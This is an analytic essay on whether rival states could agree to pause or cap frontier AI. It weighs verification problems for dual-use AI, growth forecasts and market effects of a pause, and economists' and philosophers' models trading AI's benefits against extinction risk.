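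The case for a decisive advantage rests mainly on forecasts. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It also estimated that others would match Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted its release, within six to 18 months. Ferguson compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

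### Inventing first or spreading faster

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as leaders think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain because American industry adopted new machine tools more widely and trained more people to use them. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread further.

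Ding and Allan Dafoe have made a similar argument about war. Electricity changed armies slowly and in many ways at once, and it favoured countries with a strong electrical industry. If AI follows this pattern, a short lead in training models may be worth little. Suppose one country trains a powerful model six months before its rival but takes 18 months to put it into military use, while the rival takes 12. The first country's lead in the field is

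6 + 12 − 18 = 0 months.

If AI training were paused, a country would lose less military power than its leaders fear, because its armed forces could keep finding uses for existing models.

Ding's cases unfolded over decades, but some uses of AI don't need to spread through an economy first. A small team with a model that finds flaws in software could attack a rival's networks straight away. AI agents might also speed up adoption by doing work that once required thousands of trained engineers. Ding's argument is convincing for economic strength and for armies as a whole, but much less so for a surprise attack on computer systems.

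A small team with an advanced AI model can find flaws in cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies reported the flaws to the government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public but are hurrying to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years early.

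If only one state knew of such flaws, it might be able to read its rivals' secrets. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how valuable that would be. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a capable foreign laboratory could too. The United States also relies on encryption that others could attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which both breaks and protects codes, had publicly called for faster upgrades three days before the companies' announcement. A public warning reduces any advantage, since foreign governments can upgrade too.

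The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in arguing that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, a conclusion that suits the companies. This is a good objection to one country slowing down alone, but it does not apply to an agreement that slows the adversaries too, provided each side can check that the other is complying.

### What leaders seem to believe

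American leaders talk as if AI will be decisive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and in March 2026 it asked Congress to stop states from passing laws that conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance".

Officials may exaggerate in public, but this belief seems to affect policy. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June. According to Ferguson, opposition from Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, also contributed to the delay.

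The evidence about Chinese leaders is weaker. In the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, state security head Chen Yixin called for more work to prevent risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. This sounds more like caution than a bid for dominance. Ferguson thinks Beijing must feel insecure, but he infers this from China's lag in advanced chips and models.

Ferguson expects exaggerated reports about AI in the Iran war to frighten America's adversaries. He worries that China might act before it falls further behind, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling the island's chip factories. This scenario is speculative, but a government that wrongly believes AI is decisive in war will resist limits as firmly as one that is right, at least until better evidence changes its mind.

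### Why AI would be hard to inspect

Even governments that want a limit have to check that their rivals keep to it. As Coe and Vaynman argued, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal too much other information. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to predict when this problem will be worst.

The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, are developed separately and appear in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more secrets about other weapons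 and products when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed over time. The table counts the episodes in which states reached some agreement.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 of 2, including long-range missiles after 1970 | 3 of 6, including nuclear technology |
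| High integration | 16 of 16, including warships | 1 of 5: biological weapons, with no provision for verification |

States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, although in three of them the victors imposed limits on defeated countries. States reached agreements in only four of the 11 episodes where the uses were hard to tell apart. The numbers are small, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. They count narrow agreements as well as broad ones. The lack of an agreement does not always mean that states tried and failed to reach one, since no one seems to have proposed a treaty on motor vehicles.

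The Cold War provides more detailed evidence. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space exploration and nuclear missiles. To verify the missile freeze proposed in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make limits possible, along with the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman had emphasised.

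Satellites changed in the opposite direction. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then armies and businesses depended on satellites, and the Reagan administration judged that inspections could reveal too much about them. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

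Nuclear technology is also hard to identify as civilian or military from outside, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it has few uses, so inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear trade secrets, but it still saw a benefit in letting them confirm that it was not building a bomb.

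Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI. The Pentagon used Claude in its war with Iran, and businesses use Claude for office work. Developers train military and civilian models on the same kinds of chips, and converting a model from one use to the other may take little more than new instructions and data. Armed forces and companies are also adopting AI for more and more tasks, so an inspector who examined a model closely might learn about many weapons and products at once. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in what they call the "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail.

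Their prediction applies most clearly to agreements that restrict only military AI. If states capped the training of all advanced models, inspectors would have to detect large training runs, which is still difficult and might expose trade secrets, but they would not need to know what each model was for. Such a cap would also sacrifice civilian benefits that a purely military limit would preserve. AI's commercial value therefore makes military restraint harder, because the limits that are easier to verify do more economic harm.

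Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They note that no international agreement limits these technologies, and they think this is partly because states would gain little from limiting them. States would have more to gain from limiting AI if advanced models threatened everyone.

### Rules for behaviour

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. Other countries can often see a forbidden act without inspections, though only after the damage is done.

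Governments are trying to limit autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. After more than ten years of talks, they agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to work on new rules over the next two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether they will be. All 128 parties to the convention on conventional weapons must consent to any result, so any one of them can block it.

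The states resisting binding rules are large arms producers, so military value probably explains part of the disappointing result. Difficulty verifying compliance may explain another part. A drone looks much the same from outside whether a person or a computer chose its target, so a rule requiring human control would be hard to enforce even on the battlefield. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, but several armies already use AI in war. The Pentagon issued its timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command nine days after the Geneva talks ended.

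### When would danger give rivals a shared reason?

A technology that could win a war might also harm the country that owns it. Whether this helps rivals to agree depends on how each side compares victory with the danger from its own AI. Suppose a state would gain V by winning a race for advanced AI and lose D if its own AI caused a catastrophe, which has probability q. If its rival is holding back, the state still gains by cheating when

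(1 − q)V > qD, or q < V / (V + D).

With V = 100 and D = 900, the threshold is 10 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, cheating is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, so each side is tempted. In a race between equal rivals, each is as likely to win 100 as to lose 100, so those outcomes cancel out, and the 5 percent chance of losing 900 makes the race worth −45 to each. Both would therefore prefer an agreed limit to a race, but they need inspections to trust it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, cheating is worth −100, and a state that understands the danger would hold back even without a treaty.

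In practice, leaders act on how likely they believe the danger is. Two governments might face the same danger and still fail to agree because one of them thinks its engineers can control the technology.

The kind of danger also affects whether governments limit AI. The cryptographic flaws threaten American systems as well as foreign ones, but countries can protect themselves by changing their encryption, so the discovery gives them a stronger reason to upgrade than to stop research. Bessent's greatest fear is that someone will use AI to make a disease ten times worse than covid. This could give Washington and Beijing a reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists while still building their own, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without giving theirs up. Governments have a direct reason to limit their own AI only if they expect danger from it, such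 as losing control of it.

Ferguson hopes for such an agreement and wants AI arms control to be the basis of a détente like the one that followed the nuclear dangers of the early Cold War. The Cold War record is mixed. The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and recognised that anti-satellite weapons made war more likely, but the missile freeze and the anti-satellite talks still failed. The shared danger gave them a reason to negotiate, but it did not solve the problem of inspection.

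The leading state may also want different terms from the one that is behind. Many scholars think rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a secure lead in AI would give democracies room to slow down a little. That might persuade American leaders, but China would have little reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind.

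## How much output would a pause or capability cap cost?

A pause costs the output that new AI models would have added to the economy in the meantime, minus what people gain by making better use of existing models. Nobody can observe either amount in advance, so estimates project forward from what AI yields today. The highest growth forecasts are more than thirty times the lowest.

### What AI yields now

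Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Nolan. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue for the same quarter rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion. The two companies' combined revenue is $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of world output. Google and others also sell AI, so the industry's total is higher.

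The growth may not be steady. OpenAI's annualised revenue was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). An annualised figure extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day to twelve months, and OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its own.

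Revenue also leaves out some of AI's value. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but its customers kept that money, so it was not a loss to society.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the share, so the old and new figures are not comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early autumn 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7 percent (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

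Most firms have noticed little effect from AI so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier, when only about 5 percent of firms used AI, that share was 94.6 percent. According to Tabarrok, small and large firms gave similar answers, and at least 92 percent of businesses reported no change in every sector except information.

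By these measures, a society that stopped using AI tomorrow would lose a modest amount of output, so the case against a pause depends almost entirely on what AI will add later.

### Forecasts of extra growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to hand about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks to AI, at an average cost saving of about 14.4 percent:

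0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

This is the total gain in productivity over a decade. Output would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest more. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) puts Acemoglu's estimate at 0.10–0.16 percentage points of growth.

Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he assumes AI will affect only a small share of tasks. He based the savings on experiments with early chatbots and left out any scientific discoveries that AI might make within the decade. Both choices were reasonable in 2024, but they now look too cautious because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

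*Before AI gains materialize* (Bove 2026) collects several later forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, expects AI to raise productivity by 1 percent over ten years. It calls this highly uncertain, since slow adoption or high costs would change the result. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects 1.5 percent over ten years. It assumes AI will affect a much larger part of the economy than Acemoglu assumes. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent in three years, or a little under 0.3 percent a year.

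Other forecasts are about ten times higher. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects a productivity gain of 1.5 percent a year, averaged over 106 countries. The investment company Vanguard thinks AI might raise labor productivity by 20 percent by the mid-2030s, or about 1.8 percent a year. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, says AI could add up to three percentage points to annual productivity growth, but only if adoption is widespread and AI can do difficult tasks.

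Acemoglu's arithmetic shows what such forecasts require. A 20 percent gain could come from AI taking over half of all tasks at a saving of 40 percent on each:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

That is about eleven times Acemoglu's share of tasks and nearly three times his saving. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most office work may find these numbers plausible, but only a quarter of American businesses use it at all.

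These forecasts all treat AI mainly as a cheaper way to do work that people already do. For much faster growth, AI would have to add to the workforce and to the number of researchers, which Sytsma modelled.

### Assistive tools against autonomous agents

Sytsma compared two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can make as many copies as they can afford to run. Output in Tool World is

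Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65,

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do. Suppose there are 100 workers and 50 agents that can each do the work of two people. The agents double the effective workforce from 100 to 200, so output rises to 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57 times its earlier level before anyone has built another machine.

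Companies create agents by buying computing power with part of the economy's output, so more output pays for more agents, which produce more output. Agents also do research, which raises A. Sytsma assumes that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so the number of researchers has to keep growing to maintain the pace of progress. People cannot multiply quickly enough for this, but agents might. After a take-off year, which he sets between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents, so their number can grow faster than the stock of computing hardware.

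Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Across the simulations, an agent did the ordinary work of one to ten people and the research of one to twenty, and society spent 0.3 to 10 percent of its output on computing hardware each year.

In the simulations, the economy grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent with tools and 5.8 percent with agents. The mean gap between agents and tools was 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap was 2.6. Growth was faster with tools than with agents in about 2 percent of the simulations, where the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

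The study describes the resulting difference in output as three times in some places and as 3.6 or nearly four times in others. Its table of results gives a mean of 3.55 times Tool World's output in 2045, and 3.68 times the output of a world without AI. A few extreme simulations pull these averages up. If we compound the median growth rates, 4.6 percent with agents and 2.0 percent with tools, we get

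(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65.

In a mid-range simulation, Agent World ends up about 65 percent richer than Tool World, which is a large gap but far short of three or four times as rich.

Even the median depends on guesses. The simulation results were most sensitive to how many agents a unit of computing power can run, and Sytsma's range for that number spans a factor of a thousand. The share of output that society invests in computing also mattered a lot. An average over such ranges mostly reflects the limits he chose for them.

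Sytsma also assumed that the agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or a political backlash. He treated agents as perfect substitutes for people to get a high upper bound. If agents need people to work alongside them, the shortage of people will limit growth. A few of his other choices lower the estimate, such as keeping the difficulty of finding new ideas close to its historical level. On balance, the model is better suited to showing how large the cost of restraint could be than how large it probably is.

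Tool World grows slowly because Sytsma assumes, as he acknowledges, that the human population limits both work and research. The gap he finds is therefore the output lost under a cap that keeps AI from ever working by itself. A cap at the level of today's models would lose less output, because they can already do some long tasks alone.

### The price of a later take-off

Economists discount benefits that arrive later. At the 8 percent a year that Sytsma mainly used, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. At that rate, giving up agents until 2045 would cost between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few simulations with very fast growth. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the cost rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Restraint would be justified only if its safety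 benefits were worth at least this much.

Sytsma also estimated what society would gain if the take-off came one year sooner. The median was 0.6 of a year's GDP, or about 5 percent of annual GDP for each month. The middle 90 percent of simulations ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 years' GDP. Delaying the take-off by a year would presumably cost about as much.

These figures look too high because, for each year after the take-off, he counted the whole increase in output from that year to the next as the gain from arriving a year earlier. Some of that increase would have happened without agents, through population growth and human research, and an earlier take-off would not bring that part forward. An economy that grew by a steady 2 percent a year, with no take-off, would still score about 0.2 on this measure, a third of the median.

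Sytsma then divided 1.2 years of GDP by 5 percent a month and concluded that a delay of 24 months or more would cost too much to be worthwhile. This implies that a two-year delay would cost as much as doing without agents until 2045, even though a society that waits still gets most of the benefit. The comparison is flawed because the 5 percent is a median cost of delay, while the 1.2 years is the valuation of a very cautious planner, who would also assign a lower cost to the delay.

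### How a delay compounds

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the growth forecast. Suppose AI would add g to the growth rate each year, and a pause postpones that extra growth by d years without otherwise changing it. From then on, output is lower than it would have been by

1 − e^(−g × d).

With a two-year delay and 0.1 points of extra growth, close to Acemoglu's estimate, the loss is

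1 − e^(−0.001 × 2) ≈ 0.2 percent.

With Sytsma's mean of 3.8 points, it is

1 − e^(−0.038 × 2) ≈ 7.3 percent.

The loss is $60 billion a year in one case and $2.2 trillion in the other, for an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one. The larger loss is greater than the loss in most recessions, and it persists. Yet in an economy growing at 5.8 percent a year, it delays reaching any given level of income by about 16 months.

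Under a lasting cap, by contrast, the loss keeps growing. The table shows how much lower output would be if the restraint removed all of AI's extra growth for as long as it lasted.

| Extra growth from AI, in percentage points a year | Loss after a two-year pause | Loss after 20 years of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (close to Acemoglu) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1.5 (Moody's) | 3.0% | 26% |
| 2.6 (Sytsma's median) | 5.1% | 41% |
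| 3.8 (Sytsma's mean) | 7.3% | 53% |

Under the low forecasts, even a 20-year cap costs about as much as one year of ordinary growth, but under Sytsma's mean, it costs more than half of what the economy could have produced in the twentieth year.

The formula assumes that the extra growth is steady, but in Sytsma's simulations it often accelerates. Where agents do at least 90 percent of the research, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. At that rate, an economy two years behind would produce 39 percent less than it could have. But a two-year pause might delay AI by less than two years. Chips would continue to improve during the pause, and engineers would have time to work out how to use them, so developers might catch up quickly once it ended.

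The output lost also depends on which countries join the pause. Sytsma modelled a single economy with no foreign rivals, so his figures do not cover a country that pauses alone. Such a country might lose sales and investment to its competitors, but it could also buy their AI.

### Stopping training without stopping use

The table treats a pause as a halt to all progress, but companies could keep finding new uses for existing models. In an online forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much growth would remain in that case. In this scenario, frontier training stops while the best models become free for anyone to run. Teams could still adjust a model with, say, a hundredth of the computing power used to train it. They could also improve the software that connects the model to other programs, run data centres more efficiently and reorganise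 their companies around AI.

Charlie_Guthmann knew of no good analysis of this question and did not offer an estimate. But we can add the missing quantity to the formula. If s is the share of AI's extra growth that depends on training new models, the loss from a pause is

1 − e^(−s × g × d).

At Sytsma's mean of 3.8 points, the output lost to a two-year pause is 5.9 percent if s is 80 percent, 3.7 percent if s is 50 percent and 1.9 percent if s is 25 percent.

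At first, s is probably fairly low. Three quarters of American businesses do not use AI yet, so the number that do could triple or more without any new models. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Factory owners were also slow to make full use of the electric motor, even though the motors of the time were already good enough for much of the work that motors eventually did. A pause would also let developers use their training chips to serve customers, which should make the existing models cheaper to use.

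Revenue seems to suggest the opposite. The Information attributes OpenAI's third-quarter jump partly to demand for its more recent models, and Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 helped to stall the company's growth afterwards. If customers care this much about the latest model, frozen models might soon stop attracting new business. But much of this change in revenue comes from customers switching between companies. Anthropic and Google were winning customers while OpenAI struggled, and such switching may not change total demand for AI. If every developer had to stop at the same level, none could win customers with a better model, so they would have to compete on price. That would benefit customers, though it would probably reduce developers' profits.

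Existing models can't do some jobs. Sytsma found that agents added little to growth where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and that most of the gain came when they did nearly all the research. If today's models can't take over most research, however companies use them, a freeze would prevent his fastest-growing scenarios. It would still allow the gains that Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and perhaps even Moody's expect, since many of them could come from more firms adopting AI.

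The share of AI's output gains that depends on new training probably rises with time. In the first year or two of a pause, companies would still have many uses of existing models left to try. After ten years they would have tried most of the good ones, and the models would lack information about recent events except what people had added. A short pause should therefore cost less per year than a lasting cap. But part of its cost would come later, when firms would otherwise have been adopting models trained during the pause.

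Halting AI use would be much more disruptive than halting training because businesses would lose what AI already does for them. Today that loss would be small by most measures, but it grows as more firms adopt AI. A government that waited several years and then banned use would cause a much larger loss of output than one that stopped training now.

### Why share prices would fall further than output

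In May 2026 a private investor worried about his own shares published a model of how markets would react to a pause. He assumed an international agency would restrict the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028. In his model, the restriction would cut spending on training by 90 percent and slow improvement in AI capabilities to a fifth of its normal speed. About half of AI's near-term value would depend on new training. After the pause, regulation would hold progress to half its unrestricted rate.

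In his central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. Chip companies initially lose 56 percent of their value, and the leading AI developers lose 69 percent.

These results depend on a very optimistic view of AI. The investor assumed that without a pause, markets would expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040, when AI revenue would be about $200 trillion, well above the world's entire output today. The index falls by 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and only slightly more, 29.6 percent, for a four-year one, partly because he assumed slower progress after a pause of either length.

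A fall of 27.8 percent in share prices does not mean that the economy produces 27.8 percent less. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can collapse while the company produces as much as before. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year for its shareholders, who want a return of 10 percent and expect these earnings to grow by 6 percent a year. A standard formula values the company at

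$10 billion / (0.10 − 0.06) = $250 billion.

If a pause lowers the expected growth to 4 percent, the value drops to

$10 billion / (0.10 − 0.04) ≈ $167 billion.

Shareholders have lost a third of their wealth, but the company still earns $10 billion this year. Something similar happens in real markets. On 4 December 2026, shares in the chip company Nvidia fell by 8 percent and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell by 12 percent. Investors were reacting to reports about OpenAI's revenue and a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive, neither of which had destroyed any chips or data centres.

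Share prices also measure only what shareholders receive. If a pause forces AI companies to cut their prices, some of the lost profit goes to their customers instead of leaving the economy. Markets can also overreact. The investor assumed that some people would sell in a panic or because they had to repay loans, so his index recovers more than a third of its loss within a year.

A crash could still reduce output. People who feel poorer spend less, and companies whose shares have collapsed find it harder to raise money. Builders would also lose work if developers cancelled data centres. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 319,000 new construction jobs at such sites, compared with 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI. But a government can soften a slump in spending with lower interest rates or public works, and builders can put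 up something else. These remedies would not replace the inventions that AI might have produced during the pause, which make up most of the loss in the high forecasts.

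## How large a risk would justify that cost?

Societies sometimes pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of disaster. During the covid pandemic, Americans lost about 4 percent of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this response as a benchmark for AI, although he doubts that 4 percent was the right amount. Whether a pause or cap on AI is worth its cost therefore also depends on how much danger it would remove and what removing that danger is worth.

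The $10 million or so at which US agencies value a statistical life is not the price of any particular person. It reflects what people will pay for small changes in their chance of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

which is more than US output per head, about $86,000 a year according to Gilson (2026). The $100,000 is a single sum that protects decades of remaining life, so society could spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output.

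Money spent on safety may not remove the whole risk. In his central case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years and that society could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. The best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or nobody could do much about it. He gave no weight to future generations in either calculation.

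The inputs are guesses, especially the effectiveness of the spending. But a 1 percent risk is not an extreme assumption, since the median AI researcher in a large survey put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether people should use advanced AI at all if it might make them rich or kill them. He supposes that each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as a 6 percent fall in consumption. The first year of AI is worth it, because the 10 percent gain is larger. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it is as bad as a 12 percent fall in consumption, and society should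 stop at once.

In general, using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth it adds, δ is the risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for a pause. On Sytsma's mean forecast, a two-year pause would permanently lower output by about 7.3 percent. If consumption falls in proportion, the pause is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

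7.3 / 6 ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

If AI adds close to as much growth as Acemoglu forecasts, the loss from a pause is only 0.2 percent, and reducing the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,000, would be enough to justify it. Even under the high growth forecasts, a pause could be justified if it made AI noticeably safer.

How long people should keep using a risky AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Jones compares several assumptions. In one, wellbeing rises by the same amount every time consumption doubles. Then v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today. With a 1 percent annual risk, people should continue until v reaches 10, which happens when they are e^4 ≈ 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a total risk of extinction of

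1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33 percent.

In another case, extra consumption loses its value faster, and wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. Then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. They should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk has reached 4 percent.

Under this second assumption, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth. A single gamble on infinite wealth would be worth taking if (1 − δ) × 7 > 6, which means a risk δ below about 14 percent. Jones's threshold is half that, 7.1 percent, because ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain without the gamble. Under the first assumption, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and economists often use an assumption closer to the second.

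Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth. If it also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the highest one-time risk worth taking rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. This is because an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, although most estimates of AI's value are about output.

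Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the benefits of AI may arrive more slowly than the dangers. Growth depends on automating nearly all the steps in a chain of work, because the remaining steps slow the whole process. Someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one part of the economy, such as the financial system. If he is right, a short pause early on would sacrifice less growth than the long-run forecasts suggest.

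### Counting only people now alive

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive may have good reason to accept a high risk of it. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

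In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or keep death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The threshold depends on how much the medicine would extend life. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

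One critic restated the bargain by supposing that superintelligence was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, so this version passes the same test, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. It might be the better of the two deals, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that his calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might differ morally from letting technology progress. His reply is fair, but in making it he concedes that the 97 percent figure cannot guide policy by itself.

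The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people also care about future generations and would reject even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that economic models of AI leave out much of what makes a life good when they consider only consumption, total wellbeing and survival. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he gives later years less value, the best launch dates move back slightly.

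As an argument against a pause, the simple case has a more basic weakness, because it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p and falls at rate r, and the annual death rate is m before superintelligence and n afterwards, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)].

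He sets m at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and n at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months.

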